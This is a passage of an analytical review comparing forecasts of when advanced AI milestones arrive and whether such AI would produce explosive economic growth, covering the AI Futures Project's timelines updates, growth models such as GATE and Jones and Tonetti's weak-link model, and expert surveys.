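Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also gave a simpler calculation for AC, which one can use to test the definition by hand. It starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months, and the level that corresponds to AC at 20. The number of months until AC is then:

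$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21$$

This gives May 2028. The group's full model requires an uplift of 32 in its median case, and using that threshold delays the date by only three and a half months. Changing the doubling time to 3.5 months, roughly what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, brings the date forward by more than six months. Present uplift matters even more. Starting from an uplift of 1.04 would delay the date by nearly two years. Kokotajlo treated that figure, the low end of the results of an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as something like a lower bound.

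The full forecasts show the same pattern. In August, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, and he gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so changing the milestone moved his date by about 13 months. Brendan Halstead's median for AC was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030, so changing the forecaster moved the AC date by up to twice as much.

New evidence soon moved the dates again. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. All the authors now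 expected SAR to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They based this on several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
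| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These dates differ by well over a year, even though the milestone is the same in every row. The first date is the earliest partly because only its method allows for further acceleration as AI automates more research.

The gap between SAR and TED-AI also looks small. The authors gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. At 65%, both milestones probably arrive within 2027, but at 35%, TED-AI more likely arrives in 2028 or later. For a similar gap in April 2025, Lifland simply added a year to his 2030 median for a superhuman coder to estimate when TED-AI would arrive.

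Next to these gaps, the group's revisions have been large:

| What changed | How far the date moved |
|---|---|
| Milestone, from AC to SAR (Kokotajlo, August 2026) | About 13 months |
| Forecaster, from Kokotajlo to Lifland (AC, August 2026) | 26 months |
| Method (SAR, November 2026) | About 16 months |
| Evidence and judgement between late 2025 and August 2026 (Kokotajlo's AC) | About 2 years |
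| Redesign of the model (full automation of coding, December 2025) | 3 to 5 years |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records the first part of the change in the fourth row, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The rest came by August. The redesign in the last row made the date later, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before it fully automated coding, but much of that delay has since disappeared.

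The gaps also get longer or shorter as the pace of progress changes. In the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the same step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After they allowed for slower growth in compute and in the number of human researchers, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

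Some writers doubt the latest dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he agrees that TED-AI or superintelligence would follow quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the pace and the short gap between these milestones.

He thinks Anthropic probably increased the compute it uses for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration without AI doing more of the work. He also distrusts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster, because even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep using frontier models instead of an older one.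 Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times faster, and that overall progress is only 10 to 12% faster.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the time between the two milestones. If effective compute would otherwise grow by a factor of 10.7 a year, and AI multiplies the pace of progress by a constant 1.7, Davidson's four orders of magnitude take 2.3 years. With a 10% acceleration, they take 3.5 years. The difference of just over a year is meaningful, but neither figure puts the milestones decades apart.

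Tadepalli's other objection concerns the short gap between SAR and TED-AI, which assumes that AI that excels at AI research can solve the remaining problems by doing more of it. People with long timelines often reply that these problems need data from outside AI research, especially for tasks where a good result is hard to define. METR measured the pace of research at one AI company, so its findings provide little evidence about this step. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not studied it enough to take a firm position. If it exists, the length of the gap depends on how quickly people and machines can gather experience in other fields, and faster growth in compute would do little to shorten it.

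## Checking whether the capability would produce the growth

Cotra estimated when someone could train a virtual worker, and relied on her own judgement that such a worker would make the world economy grow ten times faster. She defined transformative AI by that growth, so if her judgement is wrong, her date for it could be wrong even if she is right about when the worker could be trained. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects economists' forecasts, in which AI adds anything from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

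Part of this range comes from forecasters imagining different AI. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, summarises the calculation behind one of the lowest forecasts, by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect about 20% of US tasks, that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and that each automated task costs 27% less in labour. Total factor productivity then rises by at most 0.71% over the whole decade. This forecast covers tools that take over about one task in twenty, so it is weak evidence about a machine that can do nearly all of them. Economists who assume such a machine still disagree about growth, mainly because they disagree about what would become scarce next.

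### Workers that an economy can build

Output depends on workers, technology, and capital such as machines and buildings. An economy can invest part of its output in more machines and research, but it can't get more workers in the same way. If the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because the workers are already busy. AI that could replace workers would change this, since a company could build more of it just as it builds more machines. Economists call an input that can be built up through investment *accumulable*.

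In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss Cotra's forecast. Growth per person in the most advanced economies has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that 30% is absurd, but over a longer period growth has accelerated greatly. On the estimates Davidson used, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred.

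Davidson's explanation is a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. The loop broke around 1880 because people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if extra output paid for more AI systems and those systems produced more ideas. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation was plausible, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

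Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, express the loop in equations. Once AI can replace workers, they count it as part of the capital stock *K*, so that output is

$$Y = AK^{\beta}$$

where *A* is the level of technology and *β* describes how much output rises when the economy has more of everything physical. Research improves *A*, but ideas get harder to find. If *r* is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%, growth accelerates whenever

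$$\beta + r > 1$$

In estimates for the United States, *r* is about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 25%. Doubling all physical inputs should roughly double output, because one could build a second copy of each factory and staff it with a second set of AI workers. That makes *β* equal to 1. Doubling both research and physical inputs then multiplies output by about 2.5, and the extra output allows the next doubling to happen sooner. The condition still holds if *β* is as low as 0.68.

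This argument is strong if AI can replace workers everywhere. But the equations imply infinite output at a finite date, so they can describe at most the early part of an acceleration.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) separates automating production from automating research, which Davidson's loop combines. If machines can do all the work of production, including building more machines, growth speeds up dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, even without better technology. Automating research alone has a less certain effect. It may accelerate growth if many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but it may not if something else limits research. Trammell and Korinek reserve the term "transformative AI" for AI that lets capital replace labour closely enough to drive growth on its own.

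Cotra's virtual worker is a remote employee, so it doesn't obviously meet that definition. It could do research and office work, but people or machines would still have to do physical work such as bricklaying. The more certain of the two results therefore requires robots as well, and the virtual worker alone would mostly produce the less certain one.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about research. In their model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, they fully automate software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough, but the sceptics expect it to advance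 slowly.

### What an AI worker can cost

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how fast an economy would grow if technology stood still and it simply kept building AI workers. Using US figures for capital and labour, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

where *c* is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. For AI that needs as much computation as their best guess for the brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, they put *c* at about $15,000 at 2023 prices. The economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country.

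The result is sensitive to the estimate of how much computation the brain does. If AI needs 10^16 FLOP per second, it costs $150,000 per worker, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. If the economy invested a more realistic 20%, the same formula gives growth of about 6%. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model was also 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, so at 2023 prices her virtual worker would have fallen well short of her own threshold by this route.

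The price of compute halves roughly every two and a half years, so it falls tenfold in a little over eight. A virtual worker trained in 2023 might not have become cheap enough until 2031, while one trained in 2050 would be cheap enough immediately. So if the capability arrives earlier, the delay before the growth can be longer.

The calculation leaves out robots, and industrial ones cost about $100,000 each. It also ignores the effect of demand on chip prices. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. Many more chip factories would have to be built before the growth could happen.

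### When some tasks stay scarce

The main argument against explosive growth is that output depends on many kinds of work, and plenty of one kind doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling as long as any essential input stays fixed, however much the others increase.

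Suppose that AI can do a share *x* of all tasks and only people can do the rest. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-x}{H}+\dfrac{x}{M}}$$

where *H* is the human input and *M* is the input to the tasks that AI can do. Both start at 1, so output starts at 1 too. Now let *M* grow without limit and hold *H* fixed. The second term in the denominator disappears and output approaches 1/(1 − *x*). Unlimited AI in half of all tasks therefore at most doubles output, and in 90% of tasks it raises output tenfold. A large but finite supply achieves less. If *M* rises only tenfold, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 5.3.

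These figures assume that displaced workers stay idle. If they all move into the tasks that remain, those tasks become less scarce and the gains are larger. The elasticity matters even more:

| Elasticity | Half of tasks, workers idle | 90% of tasks, workers idle | Half of tasks, workers move | 90% of tasks, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
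| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 215 times | 10 times | 2,150 times |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of 0.3. Jones calls the scarce tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In their example, cognitive work that people could do remotely accounts for a third of GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by only 18%.

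This is close to a direct test of Cotra's virtual worker, and a gain of 18% is less than one year's growth at 20%. But the 18% leaves out later effects, such as displaced workers finding other jobs, companies investing the extra income, and AI researchers inventing better robots. In Davidson's 2023 model, the immediate gain is about fourfold. The two figures are so far apart that whether the virtual worker would produce 20% growth depends heavily on the elasticity and on those later effects.

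No direct measurement settles the elasticity between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates of between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labour in the US economy. Jones and Tonetti cite a lower estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. These estimates don't quite measure the elasticity between tasks, because companies also give machines new tasks as the machines improve. This makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves, so the true figure for tasks is probably lower.

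### The same gain at different speeds

Whether an AI system meets a growth threshold depends on how fast output rises as well as how far it can rise. A tenfold gain in output adds about 26% a year if it takes 10 years, but only 12% if it takes 20. The same capability would therefore meet Cotra's threshold only in the faster case.

| Total gain in output | Added growth over 10 years | Added growth over 20 years | Longest period that averages 20% a year |
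|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7% | 4% | 3.8 years |
| 10 times | 26% | 12% | 12.6 years |
| 100 times | 58% | 26% | 25.3 years |

Averages can hide a late burst of growth, however. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that when tasks depend on one another, automating the last ones raises output the most. Suppose unlimited AI takes over another 1% of all tasks every year, the elasticity is 0.5 and workers move freely between tasks. Growth from automation is about 4% a year when half the tasks remain and 23% when a tenth remain. Growth would then pass Cotra's threshold near the end, even if steady automation took a century. If people had to keep the last 15% of tasks forever, growth would peak at about 14% and then fall back.

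Jones and Tonetti simulated this process with automation of both production and research. They first estimated that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. That figure is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks had been automated in each period, and they describe their numbers as preliminary.

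They then ran the model forward under two assumptions. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must keep doing some essential tasks. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate, and crosses Cotra's threshold sometime between 2040 and 2060.

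Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the faster case is too cautious. The post gives that case's growth rate for 2040 as 13%, which is higher than in the March version of the paper. It predicts at least 30%, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The disagreement is mostly about capability, since someone who accepted the weak-link model but expected AI to do nearly every task by 2032 could also expect explosive growth soon after.

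Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and make its dangers arrive sooner. Faster growth requires people to automate the vast majority of weak links, but an attacker can do great harm by breaking just one, for example by hacking the financial system. This gives an economic reason for Kokotajlo's suspicion that the point of no return could come before the growth.

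### GATE and its social planner

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) combines compute, automation and growth. Like Cotra's calculation, it starts from effective compute. As developers train larger models, AI can do a larger share of tasks. Computers not used for training run "digital workers" that do those tasks. The economy invests part of the extra output in more chips and research.

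In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), a single social planner who foresees the results divides world output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner uses AI on a task whenever the benefits exceed the costs. By default, displaced workers move at once into tasks AI can't yet do. The model does include costs for expanding the capital stock quickly, and it treats tasks as complements.

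GATE's planner does almost exactly what Cotra supposes in her deployment clause, so the model is better suited to testing whether AI *could* meet her threshold than to predicting the growth statistics.

In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth passes 20% when AI can do only about 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do 50 to 70% of them. The simulation uses an elasticity of about 0.6. By the formula for workers who move freely, unlimited AI in 30% of tasks would multiply output by about 2.5 if other capital kept pace. That is enough for five years of 20% growth, so the early acceleration is possible, but only further automation can sustain it.

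Cunningham reports that the model reaches about 30% growth by 2035 with its default settings. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said he doesn't predict that rate for the United States over the next ten years. Some reasonable settings produce it, but he expects such growth to take longer and allows for errors in the model. Potlogea and Ho themselves call the model's default figure of 23% growth for 2027 extremely unlikely.

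The default investment figures are no more realistic. According to the model, the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, warns against treating the model's results as precise predictions. The model overstates growth by assuming that AI can replace people without robots or other equipment. It also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes growth too slow.

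Potlogea and Ho changed the model in ways meant to slow growth. They let AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, made investors unsure how much work AI could ever automate, and stopped displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all these changes, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive near full automation. This is good evidence that moderate bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a critical essay, objects that GATE ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions, which may matter most for what people should expect.

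### RAND's tools and agents

A RAND simulation gives a much lower average. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", AI agents can do tasks by themselves at least as well as people, and can replicate. Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median comparison.

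Adding 3.8 points to present growth of about 3% gives roughly 7%, a third of what Cotra's definition requires. So in this simulation, agents that match people at their tasks usually don't meet her definition of transformative. But when AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World's advantage reaches 25 points or more by 2045, which is enough to meet it.

By 2045, the economy with agents is about 3.6 times the size of the one without them. A steady growth advantage of 3.8 points for 20 years would make it only about twice as large. The higher figure probably reflects the few simulations in which growth explodes and the economy becomes larger by several orders of magnitude. Taking 3.8 points as the expected path would therefore miss explosive growth, the possibility that matters most to Cotra's forecast.

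The simulation also assumes that the agents are safe and that people deploy them without major transition costs or policy constraints. Its results differ from GATE's even though neither model includes much delay in adoption. According to Sytsma, the most important factors are how many agents a given amount of compute can run and how much of its output the economy invests in compute. GATE's planner chooses to invest on an enormous scale, which probably explains much of the difference.

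### Regulation

Governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or stop developers from using copyrighted data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards would be so large that countries would struggle to hold back together, and because better algorithms would gradually make powerful AI cheap enough to train in secret. They expect regulation to work more like nuclear arms control, which is imperfect, than like the rules for nuclear power.

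Their historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers often took out people, machines and blueprints, and the government eventually repealed the bans as futile. The example shows that a valuable technology is hard to contain, but even a ban that people evade can slow its spread. Regulation that merely spreads a tenfold gain over twenty years instead of ten can push growth below Cotra's threshold.

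The effect of regulation on growth depends on the form it takes. If a government forbids all use of a system for ten years and then allows it everywhere, growth starts later but may be just as fast. If it licenses one industry after another, the gains are spread over time and growth may never reach 20%. Rules that permanently reserve some tasks for people keep a weak link in place, which can limit growth even after the other tasks are automated.

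Unreliable AI could do the same without any law. If companies can't trust their systems, people will have to check the work and make the important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pessimistic case in which people keep 25% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third. If workers can move freely into the remaining tasks, unlimited AI still multiplies output by eight, which averages 23% a year over a decade. This is a reasonable reply, but if the increase took twelve years instead of ten, average growth would fall below 20%.

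### Physical limits

Economic growth must eventually run into limits on land, energy and materials. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that these limits are too far away to matter at first. People use about a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun, and have built on around 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even without any gain in efficiency, output could grow about a hundredfold before reaching these limits. If that took 20 years, growth would average 26% a year, which is within Cotra's range but slightly below the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu require.

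Trammell and Korinek ask instead what happens if land and other natural resources become scarcer as the economy expands. These resources earn less than 5% of income today. If their share stays at 5% while AI raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, the long-run growth rate rises about thirteenfold. Technological progress of 1% a year would then support output growth of 20%. If resources were harder to replace than a constant share implies, their share would rise and growth would eventually stop.

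Physical limits on the speed of growth are a better reason for doubt. Factories, power stations and mines take time to build, however large an economy the Earth could eventually support. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that peak rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help with the building. That is plausible for design and planning, but physical steps such as letting concrete set would still take time.

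### Slow adoption

Companies usually take years to change how they work. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) gives several reasons why companies may not automate a task that AI can do: somebody has to verify the results, maintain quality, accept legal liability and connect the AI to existing systems. Each of these costs money, so a task can be technically easy for AI and still unprofitable to automate.

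Earlier technologies spread slowly. According to Cunningham's summaries, Goldman Sachs found that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when half of businesses have adopted it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel found that the gains from electricity took about 30 years. However, one speaker in Epoch AI's discussion *AI in 2040* says that AI has spread extraordinarily fast so far, and that the expected roadblocks don't seem to exist in practice.

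The reply is right about how quickly people have started to use AI, but this is weaker evidence about how quickly companies will reorganise around it, which was the slow part of electrification. However, a virtual worker, unlike an electric motor, could do some of that reorganising, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records. A lag of 30 years is therefore probably too long for office work, although it may not be for work that needs new buildings and machines.

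Adoption may also have to wait for further progress in AI. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the possibility that some tasks, such as general-purpose robotics, need far more compute and data than others. They think the step from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy to full automation would take 30 to 40 years at most. A hundredfold gain averages about 17% a year over 30 years, or about 12% over 40. Average growth in their slowest case would therefore fall below Cotra's threshold, though growth in the last few years might exceed it.

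After considering all these objections, they judge explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and call any probability below 20% unreasonably low. They also warn against treating the objections as independent and multiplying their probabilities, because if vast numbers of AI workers are very good at solving problems, they will probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once.

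### The lag that each account implies

The deployment lag is the time between a capability existing and its effect appearing in output. The table shows the lag each account implies between AI that can do most remote work and growth of at least 20%. Some accounts don't give a separate date for that capability, so their lags run from the present or from the start of the simulation.

| Account | When growth reaches 20% | Implied lag |
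|---|---|---|
| GATE, default | When AI can do about 30% of tasks | None; growth comes before full automation |
| GATE with added frictions | Between 40% and full automation | Little or none |
| Davidson and colleagues | Within six years of automating software research | Under 6 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, building AI workers | When the AI is cheap enough | 0 to 8 years at 10^16 FLOP per second, plus time to build chips |
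| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | Between 2040 and 2060 | About 14 to 34 years from now |
| Sytsma, average result | Not by 2045 | More than 20 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical rate | Not by 2075 | About 50 years or more |

The lags near the top are short largely because those models assume rapid deployment. The lags near the bottom are long for other reasons, such as scarce tasks or too few AI workers, so Cotra's deployment clause can't remove all of them. The clause covers a manager who refuses to buy profitable software, but not a shortage of robots or software that can't do a nurse's job.

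Someone who expects top-expert AI in 2028 would forecast 20% growth in about 2028 or well after 2050, depending on which of these accounts they accept. That gap is much larger than the one or two years between many recent forecasts of the capability itself. A long lag can also keep growth from ever reaching 20%. If AI multiplies output by ten but the gain takes 30 years to spread, it adds only about 8% a year.

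## Forecasts built on surveys, questions and growth trends

The lags in these models follow from their assumptions. Another approach is to ask people directly how much growth they expect from very capable AI, and most of those asked expect little.

### Capable AI with ordinary growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 policy researchers who work on AI, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

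Respondents forecast US economic growth first all things considered, and then assuming AI would reach a particular level by 2030. At the highest level, "rapid" progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The rapid level is more demanding than Cotra's virtual worker, which has no body.

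| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, all things considered | Growth in 2045–2049 after rapid AI progress | Typical 80% range after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

For 2025 to 2029, every group's median was about 2.5%. The paper summarizes the experts' forecast after rapid progress as around 4%. The highest median, 5.3%, is about a quarter of the lowest rate in Cotra's definition. Yet the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and 14% to rapid progress alone. These respondents evidently treat very capable AI and explosive growth as different events.

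Part of the difference is that the survey had no deployment clause. It asked about actual growth, and the instructions warned that regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay the use of AI. In their written reasons, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and energy and chip shortages.

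But slow adoption can't be the whole explanation. By 2045 the AI would have existed for 15 years, and economists expected it to assist with 62% of US work hours by 2050 if progress was rapid. They also expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force, down from 62% now. So they were imagining a country where machines can do most things as cheaply as people, but most of the people who work today still work. That could happen if the remaining tasks are serious bottlenecks, or some respondents may not have taken the scenario literally.

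Of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, 147 finished the survey, and only two of the economists in the final sample came from the group chosen for being well known. Weighting the answers to match the pool of invited economists changed the results little, but weighting can't correct for every way in which people who agree to an eight-hour survey are unusual.

Karger and colleagues also found that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. Their test contradicted Cunningham's view that the main cause is disagreement about how capable AI will become. For example, in the economists' forecasts for 2025 to 2029, assuming rapid AI progress raised the median by only 0.8 points, to 3.3%, while the combined 80% range within that scenario ran from 1.2% to 6.4%. The researchers counted any growth above 10% as 10%, so their analysis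 probably understates how much people disagree about explosive growth.

### Every task or every job

The wording of a question can move the forecast date by decades, even when the question is only about capability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The latest round with published results, from October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Some of them estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. Both groups were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

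| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should become able to do every occupation at about the same time as they become able to do every task. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider four jobs, including surgeon, and then name a job they thought machines would be among the last to take over. That may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

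The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Respondents who gave a year for each of three probabilities put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of three years put it 34 years away.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the 69-year gap as a framing effect. But it describes the earlier milestone as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's older survey and is much weaker than requiring AI to do every task better than any worker. A long gap would be much less surprising under the weaker definition.

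The mix-up is easy to make because both surveys used the name "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the same abbreviation for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task. Forecasters in that project's 2025 survey gave a median of 2030. They were a different group and answered two years later, so it is hard to say how much of the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 comes from leaving out physical work.

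The AI researchers also estimated how likely technological progress was to speed up once machines could do every task. Their median answers gave a 20% chance that progress worldwide would be dramatically faster after two years, and an 80% chance after 30 years. So even researchers who assume that machines have this capability often expect its effects to take a long time.

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI that outperforms 90% of professionals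 at nearly all desk work, but lets it cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces. Few employers would buy AI at five times the cost, so it could easily count as AGI and still fail Cotra's deployment clause.

The same panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts gave a combined 35% chance to levels 9 and 10, which are close to Karnofsky's original, qualitative idea of TAI. Yet Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel expects rapid AI progress to double growth in advanced economies, not multiply it by ten. Many of these experts could therefore expect AI to matter as much as agriculture did without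 expecting TAI in Cotra's sense.

### The same forecasters, with and without Cotra's model

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a closer comparison because the same group forecast both compute and growth. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their predictions about hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, but keeps Cotra's estimates of how much compute TAI would need.

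The superforecasters expected slower growth in compute than Cotra did. They thought the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5, and that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years. They were more optimistic about algorithms, but their question concerned image recognition, where Cotra also expected faster progress than in algorithms for TAI. With their inputs, the model's median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

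Their direct forecasts were later still:

| Superforecasters' view | Probability by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Enough compute for TAI, from Cotra's model with their inputs | About 35% |
| AGI | 13% |
| TAI, defined as world GDP more than 15% above any previous year | 3.75% |

The model's figure of 35% is more than nine times the direct forecast of 3.75% for TAI, although this definition of TAI is easier to meet than Cotra's. The 13% forecast for AGI helps to explain the gap. The tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The drop from 35% to 13%, a factor of 2.7, probably reflects doubts about Cotra's compute estimates and her use of compute as a proxy. The drop from 13% to 3.75%, a factor of 3.5, comes from replacing a mostly capability-based definition with a growth rate. The change of definition therefore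 accounts for slightly more than half of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

The exact figures deserve little weight. The superforecasters inconsistently gave growth above 15% a lower chance of happening by 2100 (3%) than by 2070. They also expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Hadshar notes that a more expensive one had already taken place by 2023. Better inputs, though, would make the model's date earlier and widen the gap between it and the superforecasters' direct forecasts.

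### When growth might not follow

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both researchers at Epoch AI, compared their forecasts in a March 2025 podcast, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. They began with the date by which economic growth would have exceeded 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 2060, and Barnett's was between 2035 and 2040.

Barnett then forecast capability and growth separately. He expected AI capable of causing 30% growth within 10 to 15 years, perhaps sooner, but his median for the growth itself was 20 years or slightly more. The gap came mainly from doubt that capable AI would bring such growth, rather than from an expectation of slow adoption. He was only 70 to 80% sure that even a system as good as people at everything and cheap to run would do so.

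A little probability theory shows why that doubt moves his date. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the capability exists by year *t*, and let *c* be the probability that it leads to the growth. If the growth follows immediately whenever it follows at all, then

$$P(\text{growth by } t) = c \times F(t)$$

The median date for growth is the year in which this probability reaches 50%, so *F*(*t*) has to reach 1/(2*c*). With *c* at 75%, that is the year by which Barnett gives the capability a 67% chance of existing. It is later than his median date for the capability, even with no deployment lag.

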